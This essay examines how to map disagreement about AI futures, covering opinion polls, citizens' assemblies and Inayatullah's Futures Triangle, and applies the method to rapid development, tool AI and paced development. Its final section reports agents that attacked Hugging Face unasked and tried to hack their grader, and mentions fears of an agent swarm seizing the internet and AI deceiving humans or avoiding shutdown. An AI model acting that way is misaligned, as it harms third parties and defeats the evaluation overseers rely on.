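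EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of this kind, held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. Its 40 members made 20 proposals, which, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, centre on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. Human control does well in quick polls, and it is somewhat reassuring that it also mattered to people who had spent time on the subject. Forty people are too few to estimate what share of a population wants something, but an assembly is more useful for showing which reasons people find persuasive once they have heard the alternatives.

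Assemblies have mostly dealt with near-term AI policy. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a five-week inquiry by the group Project Save the World that did consider superintelligence. But its participants were members who had signed themselves up, and people who join a group with that name are probably more worried than average.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, tries to combine deliberation with larger numbers of participants. In its Global Dialogues, participants answer questions through an interface that uses AI to help them deliberate. In the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The round averaged 16 participants per country, which is enough for a rough global picture but too few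 to show much about any one country.

The 36.6% who thought a machine could decide better were judging its competence, and perhaps the politicians, and could hold that view without wanting the machine in charge. Participants also strongly preferred AI assistance that helps them understand issues and make their own choices. Another question comes closer to measuring support for giving AI authority. Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome.

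The same page also reports that 58% thought AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives, far above 36.6%. But in CIP's report, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026), 58% is the share who trust chatbots more than their representatives, and 37% is the share who think AI could decide better. CIP's review of the year probably attached the trust figure to the question about decisions. Anyone using these numbers on a map should check the exact wording.

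### Whether opinions come in bundles

Ideological sorting is the tendency of opinions to come in fixed bundles, so that one opinion predicts the rest. If people are strongly sorted, a map can group them into a few camps. Otherwise, it has to show each opinion separately, and people who disagree on one question may be allies on another.

The best-known supposed split among people who work on AI risk is between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". It became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023, revised 2024) examines whether the two camps exist.

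In *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas first reconstruct the stereotypes of the AI ethics and AI safety camps, drawing heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts. In the stereotype, the ethics camp cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and dismisses recent AI progress as hype. The safety camp cares about extinction, believes the hype and treats the problem as technical. Bristow and colleagues then use existing empirical evidence to argue that opinions are too varied to fit this binary.

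Bristow and colleagues found that people on the safety and ethics sides both want regulation, think technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously, and worry that flaws built into AI now will be hard to reverse. But people on the safety side think developers may eventually build agents that nobody can control, while those on the ethics side consider this very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The safety side also tends to value the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while the ethics side gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens.

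Because this was a review and not a survey, it can show that the stereotypes leave many people out, but not how many. Its evidence is also from 2023 and 2024. A more recent joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* showed that specialists with opposing forecasts can support many of the same policies, but it is a single case.

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of the wider public, 66% of adults called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% said the same about the concentration of power in whoever creates it. Those figures add up to 131%, so at least 31% of people must have given both answers. In the group that scored highest on a quiz about AI's capabilities, the figures were 79% and 75%, so at least 54% gave both. The public therefore doesn't divide neatly into people who fear extinction and people who fear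 powerful companies. However, people can easily rate both concerns highly, while researchers in the two camps argue mostly about which one should get the attention and money. A forced choice between the two would test that disagreement better.

Americans' views on AI don't divide completely by party either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. International control may be an exception, because Republicans were the only group in Fathom's poll that preferred national control of AGI to international coordination. This could become a partisan issue if politicians take it up.

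### Whom the researchers ask

The Foresight Institute ran a project on possible AI futures, including "Tool AI", in which systems are powerful but controllable and have limited agency. It reported that nearly every expert it interviewed preferred this future, at least for the near term. When the project appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter found this surprising. In his own poll of forum users on AI policy, a ban on AI agents had received one vote out of 39.

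The questions differed in several ways that could explain why the two results seem to conflict. The experts described a future they would like, while the forum users were choosing a policy, and someone can want a future without wanting to ban the alternatives. The policy would also have been permanent, as the commenter pointed out. One of the project's organisers replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that would let humanity develop AGI later, when it was better prepared. An expert who held that view could have voted against the ban without contradicting it.

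The two groups also included different kinds of people. The project listed 13 contributors to its Tool AI report, several of whom work on scientific tools or AI governance, and it had approached them for a project on this subject. The 39 forum users chose to answer an online poll. Neither group is a sample of AI experts in general, so comparing them can't show what experts think, and averaging their answers would be a mistake. It would be useful to ask both groups whether they would accept limits on AI agents for ten years, and then whether they would accept the same limits forever.

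Asking only people who understand AI doesn't solve the problem, because researchers can define understanding in different ways. In the 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, 72% of those with high quiz scores opposed superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, and among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% did. (Heavily regulated development was still the AI workers' most popular option, so at least a few of them must have supported both.)

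The quiz isn't a neutral measure of knowledge either. To get full marks, respondents had to know that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who already worried about these things presumably found those questions easier.

### Errors to check for

Wording that is vague or combines several issues can produce agreement that disappears once people discuss details. In the 2026 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 80% chose a statement beginning "AI should serve people, not replace them". The statement also covered privacy, child protection, concentrated power and companies' liability. The alternative combined fast progress with light regulation and leaving markets to decide. Neither statement suited someone who wants strict privacy laws and would also welcome AI successors.

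"Human control" is vague in another way, because there is no sharp line between Byrnes's helper AIs and his autonomous ones. To find out what people mean, a pollster could describe an AI that manages a country's economy and ask whether humans control it if officials can switch it off but can't follow its reasoning. The 77% who favour human control would probably disagree with one another about the answer.

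People may also form a preference during the interview, particularly on a subject they have never considered. In the institute's 2025 description of superhuman AI, respondents read that, according to many researchers, it could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. The description included both sides of the argument about development, and few respondents ended up believing in such a rapid step, so they didn't just accept everything they read. Their answers still show what people think after reading that description. Pollsters can measure its effect by giving random halves of the sample different descriptions, or by asking the same people again a few weeks later.

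The risk is greater when the interviewer is an AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a workshop where participants heard about a project in which an AI moderator interviewed 81,000 people. Some workshop participants warned that such a moderator has real power over the results, because it chooses the follow-up questions, what to remember and how to summarise the answers. A citizens' assembly is meant to help people form preferences, so its organisers should present the results as the conclusions of people who studied certain material, and publish that material.

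A third error is to report forecasts as wishes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 17% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expect a negative one. Someone who wants advanced AI very much could still expect a negative effect if they think companies or governments will mishandle it. Expert surveys can be misread in the same way. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Human Resilience in the Age of AI*, 82% of expert respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger part in people's lives within ten years, but many of them were warning about this. The organisers also didn't choose these experts at random, so the figure can't represent the profession.

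The simplest way to avoid confusing what people expect with what they want is to ask about both. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, 67% of respondents expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, but 64% thought that developers should never do it or should first prove it safe. At least 31% must therefore have given both answers, and a poll that asked only what will happen would have made them look like supporters.

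## Finding the pull, push and weight behind a future: the Futures Triangle

The Futures Triangle, a method by the futurist Sohail Inayatullah, sorts the forces that affect whether a future comes about into three kinds, one at each corner. The pull is an image of the future that attracts or frightens people and so guides what they do. The push is a present trend or driver that moves the world towards a given future. The weight is the historical inertia that resists that future, such as institutions, interests, habits and past commitments. A poll can show how many people want a future, but it doesn't identify these forces.

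### How Inayatullah came to draw a triangle

*The Futures Triangle* (Inayatullah, 2023) traces the method to a January 1997 workshop for senior academics at Southern Cross University in Lismore, Australia. The head of school wanted help with a new research agenda, and Inayatullah wanted the academics to question what a university was. At earlier meetings he had tried what-if questions, such as whether the students of 2020 would be human or AI, but the conventional view was that nothing really changes for universities and that history was on their side.

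Inayatullah could offer them a vision of a more virtual, global university that gave students more choice. He could also point to trends such as the early internet, growing numbers of international students and an ageing society. But he had to admit that the university felt like an elephant to anyone trying to move it, with a bureaucracy that audited risk instead of supporting new ideas. He put all three on one diagram, partly because the sociologist Johan Galtung had told him that a theory needs a visual shape to be useful.

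Each corner corrects a mistake that was common at the time. Popular books on "megatrends" had taught managers to talk about drivers of change, but managers usually found these interesting and irrelevant to their own industry. The trends had no clear connection to anything they wanted. The pull supplies that connection. Inayatullah took the idea from Fred Polak's work on images of the future.

Many futurists made the opposite mistake by telling people that they could achieve their vision if only they changed how they thought. The weight is there to correct this, and it owes more to Ibn Khaldun and P. R. Sarkar, who both saw history as a cycle in which elites and tradition limit what a vision can do. The academics in Lismore already knew about the weight, since they worked under deans, administrators and the federal government. They accepted that the outside world was changing but doubted that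 the university would. Inayatullah filled the push corner with trends already affecting the university, and the pull gave the academics a future to work towards.

### How to fill in a triangle

The first step is to choose one image of the future and describe it in enough detail that someone could draw it. "A sustainable city" is too vague, but "a green city without cars" will do. If a group has trouble thinking of images, it can start from the five archetypes Inayatullah describes in BBVA OpenMind's *Futures Studies Theories and Methods*: progress through technology, collapse, a repaired and more equal world that he calls Gaia, a global free market, and a return to simpler times.

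The group then lists the pulls, pushes and weights that bear on its image. Sitra's *The Futures Triangle*, a set of instructions from the Finnish innovation fund, suggests spending 30 minutes or more on this, alone or in groups of two to four. Researchers can also use the corners as interview questions, as Abdullah and Naimi did in a 2023 study of women cyclists in Malaysia. The pulls were gender equality and better cycling infrastructure. The pushes included greater health awareness, people who had taken up cycling during the pandemic, and cycling communities on social media. The weights included cities designed for cars and weak support from policymakers.

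Next, the group tests each entry. Inayatullah added these tests because people found the corners hard to tell apart.

| Corner | Test | Entry for a green city without cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | Can people see the future as a visual image? | Streets without cars |
| Push | Can someone show a quantitative increase? | Climate change and the growth of the environmental movement |
| Weight | How heavy do the participants judge it to be? | Construction and mining interests |

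The test for pushes is the strictest, and it usefully keeps out claims that the world is "moving our way". But some numbers are forecasts. Much of the case for changing education in Inayatullah's *Scenarios for Teaching and Training* (2020) consists of predictions, including a 2015 forecast from the Foundation for Young Australians that automation would take over 44% of jobs within ten years. A count of jobs already automated would pass the test, but this forecast shouldn't, because whether a trend will continue is often what people disagree about.

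The corners are easy to get wrong, even in simple cases. In an example from the UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, concern about climate change is the push, renewable energy is the pull and fossil fuel companies are the weight. But a lot of solar and wind power already exists, and its growth is measurable, so by Inayatullah's test renewable energy could equally be a push. To make it a pull, the group would have to describe the renewable-powered world that people want to live in.

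The test for weights depends on perception, whereas Sitra's instructions treat the weight, like the push, as something to fill in from existing information. Both approaches are partly right. A city's contract to maintain its motorways for 30 years is a matter of record, but its effect on plans for a green city is a judgement. It makes sense to record the contract and its effect separately, so that people who disagree can see which one they dispute.

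The fourth step is to compare the strength of the forces, but the method gives little guidance on how to do this. The push is expressed as a number, the weight as an impression and the pull as a picture, so they have no common unit. Inayatullah has since explained that he never meant the triangle to be mechanistic, though the language of forces suggests that one could add them up. In workshops he sometimes has participants act out the forces, with one person pulling, one pushing and one holding back, and then asks which felt most real. That may get people talking, but a good actor could make a weak force look strong. A more careful group could have everyone score each force privately before anyone speaks, and then discuss the forces whose scores differ most.

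Finally, the group uses the comparison to work out a strategy. If the weight is blocking the green city, its supporters can lobby against the interests that resist it. They can also strengthen the pull by telling a better story about the city, or strengthen the push by using environmental education to increase the number of voters who care about the environment. Lobbying might succeed within a year, while education could take a generation.

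Sometimes the best response to a weight is to accommodate it. Inayatullah describes a large museum that wanted to create its exhibits with the public, even by crowdsourcing them. Demand was high, but the exercise showed that much of the resistance was internal, because nobody had said what would happen to the museum's curators. The museum wanted to keep their expertise, so the solution was a mixed museum, in which experts would design some exhibits and the public would contribute to others.

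### Why globalisation fits in every corner

The tests reduce confusion about the corners but can't remove it, because the same thing can belong in different corners for different people. Inayatullah's example is globalisation. It is a push, since we can measure the growth of trade, travel and international organisations. It is also a pull for people who hope for a world where individuals, money and ideas move freely. Many people experience it as a weight, because the existing system lets corporations move across borders but not individuals.

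Suppose an exporter, a migrant and a nationalist look at the same figures for world trade. The exporter might list them as a push towards the open world he wants. The migrant might also want an open world, but see the present trading system as a weight because its rules suit companies and keep her out. The nationalist wants a self-sufficient country, so for him global trade is a weight. He would himself be a weight in the exporter's triangle, since Inayatullah names nationalists and protectionists as the weights for those who imagine a globalised world.

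The three could agree on every number and still put trade in different corners, because "push" and "weight" describe how a thing relates to a particular future. An entry that just reads "globalisation: weight" should therefore also name the future that globalisation holds back and the person who thinks so.

This makes it hard to draw a single tidy diagram, but it helps with mapping disagreement. If two people place the same trend in different corners, it helps to check first whether they have the same future in mind. If they don't, they may not disagree about the trend at all. If they do, like the exporter and the migrant, they probably disagree about how the trend works, and evidence could help.

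The words people use for the corners can hide this. Inayatullah reports that business-minded participants have begun to call the push an "enabler" and the weight a "barrier". Those words are easier to understand, but they imply that the future in question is good and that everyone should want the barrier gone. For example, a labour law that is a barrier to one company's vision might be the main achievement of another group's.

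### One triangle for each image

Inayatullah's remedy is to draw a separate triangle for each competing image. Even people who welcome globalisation may need more than one, because they could have in mind a single world market, a shared world culture or a "planetary brain". In the early 2000s he tried this with Brisbane City Council and other local governments in South East Queensland. Participants mapped four futures for the city: a green city without cars, a global "smart" city, a traditional city of houses with white picket fences, and a polluted industrial city.

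Each city had its own forces. Climate change and the environmental movement were pushing towards the green city, and construction and mining interests were the weight on it. New information and communication technologies were pushing towards the smart city, and the weight was a long-standing habit of thinking about the city in terms of cars and roads. A single triangle for "the future of Brisbane" would have mixed these forces together, so a reader couldn't have known which future the mining interests were supposed to be holding back.

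Separate triangles also show when one group's weight helps another group. The attachment to cars and roads that holds back the smart city presumably supports the picket-fence suburb, whose residents need to drive to work. The original triangle has no obvious place for a past that helps, because it treats history as a weight. In Leong and Weber's Co-Creative Futures Triangle of 2023, participants instead treat the past as a store of shared values they can take into the future. This is probably a fairer description of what people are doing when they want to preserve something.

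When a group draws several triangles, someone has to decide how many to draw and which futures to include, because a wall has room for four but not forty. That choice shapes the discussion before it begins. One way to limit this influence is to take the futures from an inventory that other people can inspect, and to have each future's supporters fill in its triangle. Opponents can then add weights that the supporters missed, but they shouldn't rewrite the pull.

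Several triangles are easier to compare when they are laid out in the same way. *Futures Triangle 2.0* (Fergnani, 2020) does this for scenarios by plotting each one against the pulls, pushes and weights, so that a group can check whether the scenarios differ. If two differ only in their titles, the group may as well merge them.

### Unequal triangles and degrees of change

Inayatullah first imagined the triangle with equal sides. In 2009, students on a course at Raffles College in Singapore argued that its shape should show how plausible the future is. They were mapping a sustainable environment for the Earth, and they drew an unequal triangle because they thought the weight of history made it unlikely that people would achieve one in time.

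Their version is better for mapping disagreement because it separates wanting a future from expecting it. Two people might agree on the image of a sustainable Earth but draw very different shapes. The standard diagram would make it hard to see that they share a value but disagree about feasibility.

If the length of each side of the triangle represents the strength of a force, some combinations can't be drawn. Strengths of 5, 1 and 1 are impossible, for example, because no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together. A group can avoid this by drawing three lines out from a central point, one for each force, and joining the ends. The larger problem is that a precise shape can look like a measurement when it is only the group's impression.

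The triangle can also show how much change people expect or want. In the Change Progression method, which Inayatullah developed with the futurist Ivana Milojević, a group places four scenarios along the side that runs from the weight to the pull. The scenarios go from "no change", closest to the weight, through "marginal" and "adaptive" change to "radical" change at the pull, where people fully achieve the future they want. Inayatullah dates their joint work on the method to the decade before 2023, but Milojević (2026) traces the idea to her doctoral research, which she published in revised form in 2005.

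Inayatullah applies the method to teaching and training in Australia and Malaysia.

| Degree of change | What happens | Story in one phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | Schools prepare students for one job, one career and one country | "Teaching for jobs that no longer exist" |
| Marginal | The internet gets faster, but classrooms and hierarchies stay the same | "Too little, too late" |
| Adaptive | Institutions train people for emerging work, such as robotics and care for the aged | "How well do you get along with your green robot?" |
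| Radical | Education prepares people for a world in which most have no job and capitalism has ended or fundamentally changed | "Strangers in a strange land" |

The four steps let people arguing about "change" say more precisely how far they would go and how far they think the world will go. A teacher might want radical change, expect marginal change and work for adaptive change in the meantime.

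But the steps are biased toward change. Inayatullah compares school under "no change" to a prison cell, and his labels for the results run from "Kodaked", after the film company that digital cameras ruined, to "futures-proof". Someone who likes schools roughly as they are would find their preferred future at the bottom of the scale. They could fairly reply that "no change" is their pull and that they have to resist the rush to reform. To represent that person, the mapmaker would have to draw a second triangle with its own scale. *Change Progression Scenario Method* (2026), a systematic review of the method's applications, suggests at least that a fair number of people have used it.

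### The Anti-Futures Triangle

In 2026, Nadya Shaznay Patel and Jawn Lim Tze-hin proposed an "Anti-Futures Triangle" for organisations that seem unable to move forward. It reverses the directions of the original. The pull comes from the past, usually a "golden age" that executives remember fondly. The push comes from futures that people fear, such as machines taking their jobs. The weight comes from the present, in the form of rigid targets, money already spent and layers of hierarchy.

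Patel and Lim argue that these forces strengthen one another. Fear makes people nostalgic, nostalgia justifies spending more on outdated assets, and that spending makes change harder. They divide the decline into five stages, each named after a type of person: restorationists, defenders, reactionaries, fatalists and destroyers. To find an organisation's stage, they ask its members which future hurts, what they want more of from the past, and what makes change feel impossible.

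Patel and Lim's example is an invented insurance company called Aegis. After a minor regulatory inquiry that ends without a fine, its compliance department freezes all changes, and even trivial experiments soon need three executive signatures. Eventually the company carries out only 5% of its pilot projects, and about 95% of its spending goes to business as usual. The example is believable, but Patel and Lim report no data from the fieldwork they mention, so the five stages are a hypothesis about how organisations decline.

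The variant is useful because it offers a causal story in which one force feeds another. It also draws attention to people whose main motive is avoiding a future they dread. In the ordinary triangle, a feared image goes in the pull corner with the hoped-for ones, because it also guides what people do. Patel and Lim treat the same fear as a push, so anyone combining the two triangles should label each feared image "feared" and put it in only one corner.

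However, the Anti-Futures Triangle is a biased way to map disagreement. A return to simpler times is one of Inayatullah's five archetypal images, so nostalgia can be the pull in an ordinary Futures Triangle. Someone who wants the town of their childhood back has a preferred future, even if it resembles the past. Calling this person a "restorationist" at the start of a decline treats a disagreement about values as a diagnosis. The label is fairer if the organisation wants to move forward and its members agree that fear is stopping them.

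### Evidence from two decades of use

In *Two Decades of the Futures Triangle*, a review in the Journal of Futures Studies, Wahab, Malik and Talib collect applications of the triangle to subjects including farming, mining, Islamic banking, nursing, museums, travel visas and the history of a programming language. They conclude that its main strength is starting a conversation among people with no training in futures work.

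One of their main examples is a workshop on Melbourne's sewers, in which more than 50 people from government, universities and community groups developed a vision for the next 50 years. Fam, Mitchell and colleagues (2014) report in *Emergence of decentralised water and sanitation systems in Melbourne, Australia* that smaller, decentralised systems emerged from the planning as a key long-term part of the city's sewerage, a departure from the usual approach. But the water utilities were also under pressure from population growth, urbanisation and more than ten years of drought, so they might have reached the same conclusion with a different workshop method or no workshop at all.

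Most of the evidence consists of case reports without controls, often written by the people who ran the workshops. For example, Inayatullah reports that professors at BRAC University in Bangladesh used the triangle, decided that a clear vision would bring them funding, and succeeded. There was no comparison with a similar university that didn't use the triangle, so we can't know how much the exercise contributed. People are also more likely to write up a workshop that went well than one that participants soon forgot.

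Researchers could run a better test without much difficulty by randomly assigning groups to use the triangle or to discuss the same question freely for the same length of time. Each participant would then describe an opponent's preferred future, and the opponent would say whether the description was fair. If the triangle helps people understand disagreement, opponents should judge its users' descriptions fair more often. Wahab and colleagues call for more quantitative studies, and for studies that follow groups over time.

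One of the reviewers, Wahab, is technical director of Metafuture.org, the think tank where Inayatullah is a researcher. That is no reason to dismiss the review, which is quite critical in places, but its favourable conclusions deserve more caution than its criticisms. The reviewers write that the triangle lacks the empirical grounding people expect from structured methods, and shortly afterwards that recent innovations have made it "empirically grounded". These innovations, which include text mining and rating scales, are new ways to fill in the triangle's corners, but they don't show that the finished triangle is right.

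Their criticisms are more convincing. The results depend heavily on how the facilitator frames the question and who is in the room, so a second group might produce a different triangle. Wahab and colleagues also found only limited evidence about whether marginalised participants influence the final result. Triangles from different places are hard to compare because there is no standard procedure.

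The triangle also captures the forces only as people see them on one day. Its pull comes from the images they have now, so it can miss a future that nobody has imagined yet. Inayatullah accepts this limitation and uses other methods to look for early signs of disruption. A group can partly make up for it by dating its triangle and filling in another a year later.

Finally, the triangle lists forces without showing how they affect each other. For example, growing trade might push a country towards an open economy, but it might also put some people out of work and so create more protectionists. The push would then be creating weight, but the triangle would show the two as separate entries. Inayatullah often follows the triangle with causal layered analysis, his method for examining the systems, worldviews and metaphors beneath an issue. For simple feedback like this, a group could just draw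 arrows between the entries.

### A check on whether two people would sort the factors alike

In content analysis, researchers sort texts into categories. A standard way to check reliability is to have two people sort the same items independently, then measure how much they agree beyond what chance would produce. Inayatullah's method does not include this check, but it is easy to add, and it tests one part of the reproducibility problem.

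Suppose that a workshop has produced 20 factors, and two coders independently sort each one into pull, push or weight. They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%. That sounds good, but they would agree on some factors even if they sorted at random. Each coder puts 40% of the factors in push, 40% in weight and 20% in pull. The chance that both would put a given factor in the same corner is therefore

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36.

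Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.34 / 0.64 ≈ 0.53.

The coders agreed on 14 of the 20 factors, while chance alone would produce about 7 matches. This gives a kappa of 0.53, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By common rules of thumb, 0.53 is moderate. The categories seem to mean something to both coders, but agreement is too low for anyone to rely on a single coder's triangle. With only 20 factors, the estimate is also very rough, with a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.85.

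The location of the disagreements can be more informative than the score. The coders' results might look like this:

| | Second coder: push | Second coder: weight | Second coder: pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: push** | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **First coder: weight** | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| **First coder: pull** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Here the coders agree on every pull, and all six disagreements are between push and weight. They can tell an image of the future from a present or past force, but they disagree on whether the force helps or hinders. They most likely have different futures in mind, as the exporter and the nationalist did. The organiser should write the image at the top of the page, have two new coders sort the factors, and see whether kappa rises.

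A high kappa wouldn't prove that the triangle was correct, because two coders with the same training could make the same mistakes. Both would also be working from the same 20 factors, so their agreement wouldn't show whether the workshop had left any out. Checking for that would require a second group, with a different facilitator, to draw up its own list.

How to interpret a low kappa also depends on the instructions to the coders. If both are told to sort the factors as a supporter of the green city would, a low kappa means that the categories or the instructions are unclear. If each sorts them from their own point of view, and one of them dreads a city without cars, a low kappa may just mean that they want different things.

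## Three triangles for AI, worked through

Marc Andreessen wants rapid development of AI with as few limits as possible. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants AI to remain a tool while humans make the decisions. Dario Amodei and more than a thousand employees of AI companies want the world to be able to set the pace of development through international agreement. Each of these futures needs its own Futures Triangle.

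The triangles below are illustrations based on evidence up to the start of December 2026. None of these people drew them, and supporters of each future would probably want to move some of the entries.

### Rapid development with few limits

The pull is the future in Andreessen's manifesto, where intelligence, energy and abundance drive one another's growth. More concretely, he says in a passage quoted by TechRadar that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls such preventable deaths a form of murder. A future without fatal car crashes passes Inayatullah's test for a pull because people can picture it. The manifesto dates from 2023, but Andreessen's firm was still promoting it in January 2026, when it reposted a podcast about it. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023) also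 discusses how technology could support marginalised communities.

The best-known data series for the push corner comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

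METR added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year.

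AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR spent August to October examining Anthropic's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the findings. By October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

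Money pushes the same way. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. But Inayatullah's test requires an increase, which a single round can't show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a better entry. It reports that the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September.

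Rivalry with China pushes at least the American side towards rapid AI development, because the US government wants to win. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The weights on this future look fairly light so far. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the most advanced AI, but some of their provisions apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that this threshold spares them the costs. Public distrust is widespread, and most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but distrust slows companies only if politicians or customers act on it.

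The electricity grid could be another weight, because data centres need power. However, METR saw no sign at Anthropic that computing power, data or algorithms would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It also said that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times and that it had no confidence in this conclusion, so the grid belongs in the weight corner, marked as uncertain.

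One obstacle, AI models' weakness at work that depends on judgement, doesn't fit the triangle. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, the models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. If this weakness lasts, it could delay Andreessen's future by years. It makes more sense to note it beside the push than to call it a weight, because it is a technical limit and not an institution, interest or habit.

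### AI as a tool

For Aguirre's side, the pull is a world that gets most of the hoped-for benefits of AGI without building AGI. The Foresight Institute's Tool AI scenario describes such a world. Aguirre contributed to it, although the institute warns that contributors don't necessarily endorse the result. In the scenario, public funds own shares in AI infrastructure and fleets of robots, and pay citizens a dividend.

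The push corner is surprisingly hard to fill. There is good evidence that people still make most of the important decisions in AI research. Anthropic's researchers told METR that their work advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous AI contributions. OpenAI also describes humans as central, and its agents succeed on their own in only 25% of tasks that involve writing code to run models efficiently.

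But these figures are only for the present, and the trend is in the other direction. From March to October, OpenAI's estimate of how often agents succeeded on their own rose from 23% to 46% for research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. An advocate of Tool AI could list the rapid growth in agent use as a push, because more people are using powerful assistants, but whether those assistants count as tools depends on how much they do before anyone checks their work.

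The advocate could also cite a poll in which 77% of likely US voters preferred that AI stay under human control. One poll can't show an increase, so the entry is "strong support, trend unknown" until somebody repeats the question.

The weights are easier to find. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. People who value agents that highly will probably resist a rule that makes the agents less autonomous. The survey covers one company, whose staff have unusually good access to agents, but other companies are trying to sell the same convenience to everyone.

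Competition adds to this. If one company's agents can run for a week without supervision, a rival that stops its agents every hour for approval will look slow. Many supporters of Tool AI want it only until humanity is ready for AGI, so some of the people pulling towards this future would eventually stop.

### Development at a deliberate pace

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from employees of AI companies, appeared on July 28, 2026. Its central request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Its stated reason is that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

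Someone could sign this without wanting a slowdown yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. In its endorsement, reproduced in newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI says pacing may be needed "at some point in the future".

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system grading them.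 He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like this could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

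The inspector at a desk inside the company is a better image than a line that rises less steeply on a chart, so a group filling in this triangle could start with the inspector.

People who say they agree with Amodei may still have a different future in mind. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Musk's version needs its own triangle because companies would keep building more powerful systems in private, which is close to what Amodei wants to prevent.

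#### What pushes towards pacing

Some of the trends behind rapid development also push towards pacing. Faster growth in the time horizon METR measures strengthens Amodei's case that safety work can't keep up. The Hugging Face attack is also a push towards pacing, though it was a single event rather than a trend. Amodei says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so a group could count them each year.

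Support for the letter is growing too. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. By August 2, according to the programmer Simon Willison, the total was 1,324. This increase of about 17% passes the test for a push, although a signature really shows that someone feels the pull.

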